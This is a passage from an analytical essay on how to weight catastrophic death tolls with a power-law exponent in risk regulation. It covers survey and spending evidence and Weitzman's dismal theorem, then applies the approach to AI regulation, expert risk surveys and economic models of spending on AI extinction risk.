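The effect of wording is another reason not to treat the answers as instructions. An agency could truthfully report that about 70% or more of respondents favored catastrophe aversion if it asked about lives saved, or the opposite if it asked about deaths.

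Some critics think that regulators already follow public feeling too closely. Sunstein, whose work Rheinberger and Treich discuss, argued in 2005 that people overestimate the chance of dreaded events and that politicians respond by spending too much on preventing them. Stephen Breyer, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, described such a "vicious circle" in 1993, using toxic waste as an example. But the people who answer these surveys also bear the risks and pay for safety, which gives their considered opinions some authority.

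A regulator can address the reasons behind people's answers without changing the exponent k. If people object to unequal risks, a limit on individual risk protects the most exposed directly. If they want someone to answer for repeated small accidents, the regulator can investigate those accidents and penalise careless operators. People's answers would be a reason to change k only if they cared, for its own sake, whether deaths happen together.

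To find out whether people want to weight catastrophes more heavily than expected value does, researchers would need to describe each option in terms of both deaths and survivors, hold everyone's individual risk constant, and state how many expected deaths the choice would add. Participants could then reconsider their answers. The students in Slovic and his colleagues' study chose to prevent the small accidents even though this meant more expected deaths, but they were asked about accidents with 300 deaths, so we don't know what they would have chosen for a catastrophe a million times larger.

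## How an exponent can be chosen, and how much depends on it

An agency that adopts the power formula has to choose k. It can look at what regulators have done, what people say they want, or what companies and governments spend on safety. It can also estimate the indirect damage of large accidents, or convert a moral judgement into a number. Nearly all the evidence comes from accidents with at most a few thousand deaths, so anyone who applies the resulting k to a global catastrophe is extrapolating about a millionfold.

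### Copying existing rules

Lentz (2007), in *Acceptability of Civil Engineering Decisions Involving Human Consequences*, explains that regulators often base conventional safety criteria on the safety levels of earlier projects and give little or no weight to the cost of more safety. This method gives exponents from 1, the slope of the British line, to 2, the slope of the Dutch line. The American reactor committee's exponent of 1.2 falls between them. Dam regulators disagree in the same way. *Risk aversion in life safety risk guidelines for dams* gives examples of both risk-neutral and risk-averse guidelines and describes how organisations differ in setting their criteria.

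Regulators may have chosen these exponents for reasons that do not apply elsewhere. The Dutch exponent of 2, for example, follows from a rule about standard deviations, and an agency that copies it for another hazard may not have the same justification.

### What people say and what they spend

Surveys of the public mostly give exponents below 1. Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer’s risk aversion*, got much higher values from his colleagues at IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute. He asked them by how much one would have to divide an accident's probability in order to divide its risk by 2, 3, 5 or 10. Someone who thinks in expected values repeats the number in the question. Momal models other answers with a formula that puts the exponent on the probability:

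risk = p^(1−d) × harm

This ranks single accidents in the same order as the power formula with k = 1/(1 − d). A respondent with exponent k would divide the probability by 10^k to divide the risk by ten. Farmer's original line corresponds to a d of about 0.33 and a k of 1.5, so a respondent with that exponent would divide the probability by about 32.

In four interviews, the average answers implied a k of about 1.5 for a severe accident with controlled releases, and 1.7 for a major accident with releases like those at Fukushima. Momal then collected 37 paper questionnaires. Up to 50% of the answers about the severe accident were neutral, as were up to 30% of those about the major one. Without the neutral answers, the averages implied a k of 1.7 to 1.8 for the severe accident and more than 2.5 for the major one.

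Many of these answers look like rules of thumb. Some respondents repeated the number in the question (k = 1), some squared it (k = 2), and others multiplied it by ten. Nobody's answers showed a slight aversion. Respondents found the task extremely difficult, and many seemed to think they were taking a test. Momal concludes that interviews would work better. Even if the answers are sincere, an exponent that rises with the size of the accident is evidence against using a single k.

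Spending can also reveal an exponent. If a government pays v to prevent a death in a single-death accident and V to prevent each death in an accident that kills n people, then:

V / v = n^(k−1)

For an accident with 1,000 deaths, paying twice as much per death implies k = 1.1.

But companies and governments also spend money on safety because of the law and public pressure. Lentz notes that a facility's owner will count harm to outsiders in a cost-benefit analysis only if the owner is liable for it regardless of fault. Bankruptcy limits even that incentive. If a company worth $1 billion owes $1 million for each death, 1,000 deaths would use up everything it has. If it spent only to protect its own assets, it would pay no more to prevent an accident that kills 10,000 people than one that kills 1,000, which implies an exponent of zero over that range.

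An older approach infers the exponent from accident records. It assumes that the relationship between the severity and frequency of accidents reflects society's attitude to risk, an idea Rheinberger and Treich trace to a 1969 paper by Starr. If accidents with ten times as many deaths were 32 times as rare, this reasoning would give a k of 1.5. However, large accidents may be rare for physical reasons, as large earthquakes are, or because few people live near the hazard.

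### Fitting k to a damage model

A damage model estimates how much harm an accident does beyond the deaths. Suppose researchers study industrial accidents and convert all the harm, including lost homes and jobs, into an equivalent number of single deaths:

| Deaths | Total harm | Harm per death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 | 400 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 |

Harm per death is n^(k−1), and here it doubles for each tenfold rise in deaths. So:

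10^(k−1) = 2

k = 1 + log₁₀ 2 ≈ 1.30

The researchers would plot total harm against deaths on logarithmic scales. Real data points would be scattered, so they would take the slope of the best-fitting line as k. This would be 1.18 if harm per death grew by half for each tenfold rise in deaths, and 1.70 if it grew fivefold.

Høj's prices can be used to check a proposed exponent quickly. At 7 million francs for a single death, k = 2 implies that an accident with 100 deaths does about 69 billion francs of damage on top of the 700 million for the deaths. For an analyst who thinks the additional damage is closer to 700 million, the matching k is about 1.15.

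The fit describes only accidents within the range of sizes in the data. At k = 1.30, each of 8 billion deaths would count as about 960 deaths, and at Høj's price the total harm would exceed 500,000 years of the world's economic output. Damage to homes and jobs cannot keep growing at that rate, because it cannot exceed the value of everything people own and produce.

A poor measure of harm can also make an exponent above 1 seem necessary. Momal argues against averages by comparing a 10% chance that a one-gram grain of sand falls on someone's head with a one-in-10,000 chance that a one-kilogram stone does. The expected weight is 0.1 grams in both cases, but only the stone is worth preventing, because the grain of sand does no harm. An analyst who counted injuries instead of grams would rank the stone as worse even at k = 1.

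### Asking for a moral judgement

Broome (2013), in *A small chance of disaster*, argues that a small chance of disaster may be the most important consideration in a decision. To know whether it is in the case of climate change, he thinks, we need a moral judgement about how bad the disaster would be. One can turn such a judgement into an exponent by asking how many separate single-death accidents would be as bad as one accident with n deaths. If the answer is M, then k = log M / log n. For an accident with 1,000 deaths:

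| Equally bad number of single-death accidents | k |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1.10 |
| 4,000 | 1.20 |
| 10,000 | 1.33 |
| 1 million | 2 |

This question measures what k is meant to express, as long as the person answering ignores damage the analyst counts elsewhere. But small differences in the answer matter a great deal at larger scales. Someone who says that one accident with 1,000 deaths is as bad as 5,000 accidents with one death each, instead of 4,000, has a k of 1.23 instead of 1.20, which more than doubles the weight of 8 billion deaths. Analysts should therefore ask about accidents of several sizes. A person with k = 1.2 should say that one accident with a million deaths is as bad as 16 million accidents with one death each. If they say one million, a constant exponent does not describe their view.

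A judgement about extinction itself can give a much lower exponent. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner valued the prevention of human extinction at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. Rheinberger and Treich report that he used an inflated value per life to reflect the horror of extinction. His value per life is 3.5 times the $8 million used by the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency. For an event that kills 12 billion people, multiplying the value per life by 3.5 implies a k of about 1.05.

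An agency that asks many people for an exponent must also decide how to combine their answers. Suppose 99 people choose k = 1 and one chooses k = 2. Averaging the exponents gives k = 1.01. If the agency averages the weights instead, the person who chose k = 2 accounts for about 91% of the weight of an accident with 1,000 deaths, and for nearly all the weight of an extinction. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds a similar effect in climate economics. A catastrophe can count as infinitely bad in society's combined valuation even if it does not for any individual, because the combined valuation can depend on the most risk-averse people, however few they are.

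### When the largest accidents determine the total

How much the choice of k matters depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they grow. Suppose accidents with at least n deaths happen F1 × n^(−a) times a year, and the largest possible accident kills N people. Then:

R = a × F1 × ∫ n^(k−a−1) dn, from 1 to N

R = a × F1 × (N^(k−a) − 1) / (k − a)

If k is less than the tail index a, the term N^(k−a) shrinks towards zero as the cap N grows, and R approaches a × F1 / (a − k), so the largest accidents add little. If k is greater than a, the term grows without limit, so the cap determines R, which is infinite without one. If k equals a, R is a × F1 × ln N, which also grows without limit, but slowly.

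The table shows R at three caps for a hypothetical hazard with a = 1.5 and one fatal accident a year. The last column sets the cap at 8 billion, roughly the world's population.

| k | R if the largest accident kills 1,000 | R if it kills 1 million | R if it kills 8 billion | Share from accidents above 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.91 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.1% |
| 1.2 | 4.37 | 4.92 | 4.99 | 1.5% |
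| 1.5 | 10.4 | 20.7 | 34.2 | 39% |
| 2 | 92 | about 3,000 | about 268,000 | 99% |

Only one in a billion of these accidents kills more than a million people. Leaving those accidents out would hardly change the total at k = 1.2, but at k = 2 they make up almost all of it, and accidents with more than 2 billion deaths make up half. Nobody has records of such accidents, so the analyst would be reporting an assumption about how far the power law extends.

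The tail index, a, matters as much as k does. If a were 1.1 instead of 1.5, accidents above a million deaths would make up 66% of the total at k = 1.2 and 17% at k = 1. An analyst with a short accident record may not be able to tell whether a is 1.1 or 1.5.

The choice of harm measure can also make the worst accidents dominate the total, without any exponent. Suppose every accident the uncapped curve puts above 8 billion deaths is an extinction, and an extinction means the loss of 10^17 future lives, Kent's figure. These accidents would add about 140 to the total at k = 1, compared with 3 from all other accidents.

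### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman found a similar infinity. He asked how much consumption people should give up today to have slightly more in a future that might be disastrously poor. An extra unit of consumption is worth more the poorer that future is.

Economists often assume that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a known spread. Extreme losses are then so improbable that the expected value of additional consumption is finite. But researchers have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and once they allow for their uncertainty, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has tails that follow a power law. More observations raise the tail index but never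 remove the power law.

As the logarithm of consumption falls, the value of additional consumption rises exponentially. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value is infinite whatever the tail index. This result, called the "dismal theorem", is harder to avoid than the similar problem with deaths, where the expected value is finite as long as k is below the tail index.

Weitzman makes the answer finite by assuming a lowest possible level of consumption, which he derives from a parameter like the value of a statistical life. If η is 2, the floor is about 1% of present consumption when this value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, and about 0.1% when it is 1,000 times. Additional consumption is worth about 100 times as much at the lower floor as at the higher one. Weitzman thinks the right figure for the loss of civilisation is presumably much higher than 100,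 but nobody knows how much higher. He stresses that the problem therefore remains, because the finite result depends on the floor.

#### The critics

Millner sorts criticisms of the theorem into three groups. In the first, some economists argue that the theorem concerns only the first small transfer to the future. They say an infinite value for that transfer means that society should transfer something, but the best amount can still be moderate. Millner answers that this assumes people can provide for the future with certainty, whereas a climate catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of policies. He also rejects the second group, criticisms of the fat tails, but accepts the third, the objection that the theorem relies on an unsuitable utility function.

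To show when a policy analysis gives a finite result, Millner assumes that consumption falls as T^(−γ) when temperature T is large. The loss of utility then grows as T^k, where k = γ(η − 1). Millner's condition is k < a, where a is the tail index for temperature. This is the same rule as for deaths.

With γ = 2, as in William Nordhaus's climate model DICE, and η = 2, the exponent is 2. One published distribution of warming has a tail index of 1, which is below 2, so the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman's rough figures are a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. These imply a tail index of about 2.3, so the expected loss is finite. Whether the expected loss is finite therefore depends on which estimate of the tail is used, and Weitzman calls his figures "wildly uncertain".

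Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, attacks the assumption of unlimited harm. Suppose society could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. Under the utility function in the theorem, it should pay even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. The power formula avoids this because the number of people is finite. At $8 million for a single death, deflecting an asteroid that would kill 8 billion people is worth $10 trillion if the chance of impact is at least:

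- one in 6,400 at k = 1;
- one in about 610,000 at k = 1.2;
- one in about 51 trillion at k = 2.

The last figure is finite, but hardly more useful to a government, since nobody can estimate so small a probability.

Nordhaus also proposes a practical test of whether the extreme tail controls a decision. A planner deciding how far buildings must be from an earthquake fault might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, then repeat the analysis at 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. The tail does not control the decision if the required distance levels off, but if the distance keeps growing, the analysis has no stable answer. Nordhaus found that economic disasters in the historical record did not have tails fat enough for the theorem to apply, though he thought other hazards might.

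He adds that a dominant tail need not affect a choice. If no available policy could stop the largest asteroids, they would contribute the same amount to R under every option and cancel out in the comparison. An agency should therefore apply his test to the difference in R between its options, since R may depend on the cap even when the difference does not.

### A second parameter for uncertainty

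Analysts have used a single exponent since the 1970s and have often called it "risk aversion". Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, shows that this name is wrong because the usual formula represents aversion to disasters but is neutral about risk. Uncertainty about how often accidents happen does not affect its result. He proposes a family of functions with separate parameters for aversion to disaster and aversion to risk.

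A simple rule of this kind raises R for each possible accident frequency to a second exponent, b, and averages the results. Suppose Plant A is known to have two accidents per million years, Plant B is equally likely to have one or three, and each accident at either plant would kill 100 people. The power formula scores the plants equally at every k. With b = 2, leaving out a factor common to both plants, A scores 2² = 4 and B scores (1² + 3²)/2 = 5. The rule rates B as equal to a plant known to have 2.24 accidents per million years. The agency can set k to 1 and still penalise uncertainty, or set k above 1 and use b = 1 to avoid penalising it.

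The drawback is that there is another number to choose. The scores in this example also stop adding up across plants, because the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares. Judging two plants together can therefore give a different answer from judging them separately, even when everyone agrees on what counts as an accident.

### What counts as one event

That agreement is often missing. A disaster with 1,000 deaths has a weight of about 3,980 at k = 1.2. If the agency records it as ten accidents with 100 deaths each, the total weight falls to about 2,510. At k = 2, the same split reduces the weight from one million to 100,000. In general, splitting an event into m equal parts divides its weight by m^(k−1).

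The reason for raising k can help decide which deaths count as one event. If large accidents are worse because they overwhelm hospitals, deaths belong to the same event when they occur in the same region within a few days, so ten fires in distant cities on one day would be ten events. If the concern is that a town may lose its institutions, several floods there over a few years could count as one event. An agency whose only reason is that deaths are worse when they happen together still has to define "together".

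The boundary affects the tail index too. Grouping accidents produces fewer small events and more large ones, which makes the tail fatter. An analyst who takes *a* from one database and *k* from another should check that both use the same definition of an event.

#### Limits for a plant, an industry or a country

Since R is a sum, a regulator can divide a national limit among plants. If a country's chemical plants may have a total R of 10 and there are 100 of them, each can have 0.1. But if the regulator fixes the limit at 0.1 per plant and the industry grows to 1,000 plants, the total can reach 100 while every plant complies. A limit for the whole industry prevents this, but the regulator must then decide whether, say, chlorine and ammonia producers are one industry or two. If each industry has the same limit, counting them as two doubles their permitted risk.

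A limit for each country gives a country of one million people the same allowance as a country of one billion. It also gives global disasters too little weight. Suppose a catastrophe killed 40 million people in each of 200 countries, and every national agency counted only its own country's dead. Together, the agencies would give the 8 billion deaths about a third of their proper weight at k = 1.2, and 1/200 of it at k = 2. The national totals would add up to the global one only at k = 1. An agency that wants to weight global catastrophes more heavily therefore has to count deaths abroad as part of the same event.

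### A procedure

None of these methods establishes a correct k, but an agency can check whether its decision depends on which k it uses. Suppose it can afford one of two programmes. The first would prevent 12 road accidents a year that each kill one person. The second would remove a one-in-200 yearly chance of a chemical disaster that would kill 1,000 people and require an evacuation costing $2 billion.

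1. **State the harm measure.** The agency counts deaths and converts the evacuation into deaths at $8 million each, which gives 250.
2. **Remove double counting.** It adds the 250 separately, without an exponent, and does not also raise k because disasters force people from their homes.
3. **Fix the event boundary before calculating.** The disaster would consist of ten linked releases with 100 deaths each. The agency decides to treat it as one event, but also calculates the result for ten.
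4. **Report results for several values of k, always including 1.** For a hazard with accidents of many sizes, the agency also states the tail index and the cap, and repeats the calculation with a lower cap.
5. **Flag any decision that flips.** It gives the value of k at which the ranking changes and the expected deaths on each side.

The weighted risk that each programme would remove per year is:

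| k | Road programme | Chemical programme, one event | Chemical programme, ten events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1.1 | 12 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 21.2 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 12 | about 5,000 | about 500 |

The ranking changes at k = 1.11 if the disaster is one event and at k = 1.17 if it is ten events. Both values are well within the range that regulators have used, so the agency should flag the decision. If it chooses the chemical programme, it has to defend to the public both an exponent above 1.11 and seven more expected deaths a year.

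## Applying the formula to catastrophes from advanced AI

Laws on AI already combine the probability of harm with its severity, but they do not raise a death toll to a power. The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, defines risk as a "combination" of the two but does not specify how to combine them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) compares several interpretations of this definition.

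The simplest is expected risk, which is the same as expected harm (k = 1). Gasiola and colleagues warn that it has a "blind spot", because a system with a very low probability of extreme harm could score low enough to count as minimal risk. A severity-first regulator looks first at the possible harm, and estimates probabilities only for systems that could do serious harm. Gasiola and colleagues think this approach fits the Act better. For example, the Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, whatever the probability that a particular system would harm someone.

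Multiplying probability by severity can give a low score to a risk with a terrible worst case, but this is less of a problem for the largest catastrophes. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, which no regulator would call minimal. A supporter of k = 1 would reply that a risk with a low score really is small. An exponent above 1 would raise the score, but no exponent can reproduce a ban that applies regardless of probability.

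The Act also considers a system's purpose and the cost of regulating it. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces but permits it for medical or security reasons. Benefits therefore affect how a system is classified, but the weighted-risk formula omits them unless the analyst adds them.

Companies make many of these estimates about their own systems. Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever definition gives the lower figure. Suppose a chatbot holds a billion conversations a year, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a death. The company can report either that chance per conversation or the 63% chance of at least one death in the year. A company that has never recorded a death can also claim a probability of zero.

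*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also uses expected harm, adapting the way banks assess loans. It multiplies the probability that an AI agent acts harmfully by the severity of the harm and by the "blast radius", or how much the agent can reach. Severity depends on whether anyone detects and repairs the damage in time, and a capable attacker who deletes logs makes repair least likely when the damage is greatest. Suppose two failures are equally likely. One does 10 units of damage, of which operators repair 90%, and the other does 1,000 units, of which they repair 10%. The average remaining damage is about 450 units, but multiplying the average damage by the average share left unrepaired gives only about 250. Correcting that mistake gives large failures more weight while k stays at 1.

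### Cut-offs as step-shaped weights

Some laws count only harms above a fixed size. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, calls a risk catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion in damage in the version of its RAISE Act passed in June 2025. Researchers often set the threshold much higher. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly 10% of the world's population, or 800 million people.

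A cut-off at c deaths works like a weight with a single step. An event with fewer than c deaths has weight 0, and every other event has weight 1. The weighted risk is then the probability of an event with at least c deaths. With c at 50, a 2% chance of 60 deaths counts as twice as bad as a 1% chance of extinction, and a 2% chance of 40 deaths does not count at all. The step behaves like an infinite exponent at the cut-off and an exponent of zero above it.

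Legislators can defend this because they use the cut-off only to decide which risks a developer must deal with. But a developer with a limited safety budget also has to rank those risks, and the cut-off can't be used to rank two risks that are both above it.

Developers' policies mostly use thresholds for what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes these capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, used in place of a direct statement of likelihood and severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of one developer's threshold, which a model reaches if it would let a non-expert reliably make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That threshold doesn't distinguish a weapon that could kill 100 people from one that could kill 100 million. The 2025 review recommends that the developer state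 the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends using probability times severity in the long term, which corresponds to k = 1. However, its main example is closer to a step function of severity. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures of an aircraft to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. A failure is catastrophic if the plane could not continue to fly and land safely, regardless of how many people are on board.

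*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the choice of criterion may reflect an ethical viewpoint. Nobody has settled that choice for AI, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that without a risk tolerance accepted by society, developers can claim their systems are safe by thresholds that outsiders can't verify.

### Break-even probabilities

Suppose AI systems have a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. An extinction risk weighs the same when its yearly probability is:

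p = 0.1 × (1,000 / 8 billion)^k

The table gives this break-even probability. It also compares an extinction risk of one in a million a year with the accident, and gives the value of removing that risk for a year if preventing a single death is worth $8 million.

| k | Break-even probability of extinction | Weight of a one-in-a-million extinction risk, relative to the accident | Value of removing that risk |
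|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 1 in 6.3 million | 6.3 times | $1.7 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 80 million | 80 times | $64 billion |
| 1.2 | 1 in 1.9 billion | about 1,900 times | $6.1 trillion |
| 1.5 | 1 in 226 billion | about 226,000 times | about $5,700 trillion |
| 2 | 1 in 640 trillion | 640 million times | about $500 million trillion |

Anyone who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million a year or more should therefore rank it above the accident at k = 1, and even at k = 0.84, the value Rheinberger estimated from road accidents. The ranking reverses only if k is below about 0.72. Counting the loss of future generations would widen the gap.

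Most published estimates are far above one in a million. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median probability of an existential catastrophe was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Participants in a forecasting tournament put human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, or roughly one in 2,500 a year if the risk is spread evenly. With any of these estimates, extinction is the largest item in the sum even when the exponent is 1.

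The exponent k can still change how smaller harms rank. Suppose a regulator can either prevent 2,000 separate deaths a year from faulty medical advice or remove a 1% yearly chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack kills 100,000 people. The first option prevents twice as many expected deaths, but the formula gives the cyberattack more weight if k is above 1.06.

The choice of exponent also changes how much to spend. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year. Removing the one-in-a-million risk for one year would be worth less than 0.1% of a year's output at k = 1, about 6% at k = 1.2, and more than fifty years of output at k = 1.5.

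### Re-ranking the risks in an expert survey

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 AI risks, experts with relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to describe the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

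| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

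The five levels are not evenly spaced in deaths, but the average treats them as if they were. A "substantial" outcome kills 1 to 99 people, a "severe" one up to a million, and a "catastrophic" one more than a million. Suppose a risk has a 30% chance of killing 10,000 people and a 20% chance of killing a million. The larger outcome accounts for 98.5% of the expected deaths at k = 1 and 99.4% of the weighted risk at k = 1.2.

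If every catastrophe killed the same number of people, the chance of catastrophe would almost determine the ranking at any exponent of 1 or more. Competitive dynamics, the race between developers or states, would fall from joint first to fourth. False information would drop out of the top five, because the chance of catastrophe is about 17% for AI systems that pursue their own goals and about 14% for governance failure. But the intervals overlap enough to leave much of the new order uncertain.

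But catastrophes in the survey's top level range from a million deaths to extinction, a ratio of 8,000 to 1. Suppose 1% of the catastrophes from dangerous capabilities would kill everyone, and the rest, like all those from false information, would kill a million people each. The average catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would then weigh 81 times as much as one from false information at k = 1, about 480 times as much at k = 1.2 and 640,000 times as much at k = 2. To apply an exponent, Saeri and colleagues would have to ask the experts how likely a top-level catastrophe is to cause extinction.

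#### Harms other than death

An outcome also counts as catastrophic in the survey if it costs more than $100 billion or brings a permanent authoritarian regime. At $8 million per death, $100 billion equals 12,500 deaths, one-eightieth of a million. An analyst who treated every catastrophe as equal to a million deaths could overstate some 80-fold at k = 1 and about 190-fold at k = 1.2. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equally bad, and suggest that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths.

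A formula based on deaths gives a bloodless dictatorship no weight at any exponent. One could instead apply the exponent to the levels from 1 to 5, but these numbers only rank the outcomes. At k = 2, a catastrophic outcome (level 5) would have a weight of 25 and a severe one (level 4) a weight of 16. For a catastrophic outcome to weigh 100 times as much as a severe one, k would have to be about 21. When severity is measured in deaths, k = 1 gives a million deaths 100 times the weight of 10,000, so the same view can require very different exponents on different scales.

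*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, avoids this mistake by calculating expected losses only for harms with a measurable amount, such as money or hours of lost service. For other harms, the analyst estimates the probability that the harm reaches a given severity. Srivastava rejects a single overall score, so the analyst still has to weigh a loss of freedom against a loss of life.

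### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) assumes AI will be developed and asks how much safety is worth. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year of American GDP per head.

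That figure is what removing the whole risk would be worth, and spending may remove only part of it. In his baseline case, extinction has a 1% chance of happening once, after ten years. No amount of money can eliminate more than half of the risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the part that can be eliminated. If s is the share of GDP spent on safety each year, his equation with these values is approximately:

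e^(6.93 × s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)²

The left side rises because each further dollar removes less risk. The right side compares the value of the lives at stake with the consumption people give up, and it falls as spending makes them poorer. The two sides are equal at s = 15.8%, a level of spending that cuts the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%.

When Jones varied the assumptions over 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the simulations, because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. Nobody knows how effective safety spending would be, so these figures are weak evidence for any particular budget. They do show that a large budget can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test that places no value on future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline to 29.5%.

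The exponent on (1 − s) is η, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which Jones sets at 2. It is different from k, which equals 1 here because Jones weights every death equally.

Multiplying 4.23 by 8 billion to the power k − 1 shows the effect of the exponent k, assuming that everyone in the world has an American's income and value of life. The table gives the new solution to the equation for each exponent.

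| k | Share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0% |
| 1 | 15.8% |
| 1.2 | about 60% |
| 1.5 | about 95.5% |
| 2 | about 99.98% |

Spending falls to zero when k is below about 0.94. Exponents that looked moderate for industrial accidents give results here ranging from no spending to more than half of all income. At k = 2, people would have one dollar in every 5,000 left to live on.

### How much growth to give up

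A government could also avoid the risk by not developing the technology. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones weighs the extra consumption from AI against a one-time chance that it kills everyone. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, large gains can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 or more, the acceptable risk is much lower.

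In a simplified example, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and AI would make people 20 times richer. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 6 + ln 20, or about 9, so people should accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/9, or one in three. If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today, so it stays below 7 however rich people become. It rises only from 6 to 6.95, and the acceptable risk is about 14%.

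The coefficient lowers the acceptable risk by making extra wealth less valuable, not by making extinction worse. It doesn't reduce the value of longer lives in the same way, because each added year of life brings a full year's utility. If AI raised growth to 10% and also halved mortality, so that people lived 200 years on average, people in Jones's model would again accept about a 30% chance of extinction.

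*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also compares AI's economic benefits with the risk of extinction. It finds that even improbable catastrophes justify large investments in safety, and that in some scenarios people would prefer not to develop AI.

#### The nearest thing to an exponent for AI

Proposals to raise the deaths in an AI catastrophe to a power are hard to find. The closest is an online essay, *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, which applies a nonlinear function to population size. It first lets AI speed up population growth as well as economic growth. If every additional person adds the same amount of value, a planner should take enormous risks for a larger future population. The essay then replaces the population N with ln N, so that each doubling of the population adds the same amount of value, and finally with a function that levels off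 faster.

If the population would grow by 1% a year without AI and 2% with it, the highest acceptable extinction risk is:

- 30% in the original model;
- 52% with AI's effect on population growth included;
- 36% with ln N;
- 8% with the function that levels off faster.

The essay uses the logarithm because it corresponds to the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that avoids ruin over repeated gambles. The author argues that the Kelly rule is still too risky for many stock traders, and that a society should therefore be more cautious.

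Unlike n^k, the change in ln N depends on the share of the population that survives. Doubling a loss from 1% to 2% of the population multiplies the harm by 2.01, almost the same as at k = 1, but doubling it from 49.5% to 99% multiplies the harm by 6.7, as n^k would with k at about 2.75. A function of this shape could give extinction special weight while still weighting ordinary accidents almost in proportion to deaths.

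But the acceptable risk depends on the unit in which the planner counts people. The logarithmic version sets today's population to 1, and ln 1 is zero, the same value the model gives extinction. With population growth alone and a discount rate of 3%, doubling the growth rate from 1% to 2% would justify a 50% risk of extinction if today's population is set to 1, but only about 1.4% if it is set to 8 billion. The power formula avoids this problem because it compares death tolls only by their ratio.

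### Deaths that AI might prevent

AI might also save lives, for instance by speeding up medical research. Suppose it would prevent 10 million deaths a year for ten years, or 100 million in total. The table shows the highest one-time extinction risk worth accepting for that benefit, first counting each prevented death as a separate event and then counting all of them as one event.

| k | 100 million separate deaths | One event with 100 million deaths |
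|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 1.2 | 1 in 7,650 | 0.52% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 7.2 million | 0.14% |
| 2 | 1 in 640 billion | 1 in 6,400 |

At k = 2, the choice between the two columns changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 100 million. Cancer and heart disease kill people separately, so an analyst who weights accidents one by one should use the first column. The second column would apply if AI prevented a single pandemic that would otherwise kill 100 million people.

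With any exponent much above 1, curing a common disease carries very little weight compared with extinction. Someone who would refuse to accept a one-in-a-million risk of extinction to save 100 million lives may welcome that result. Others will see it as a reason to reject the exponent, since at k = 1.5 the planner lets 100 million people die to avoid about 1,100 expected deaths.

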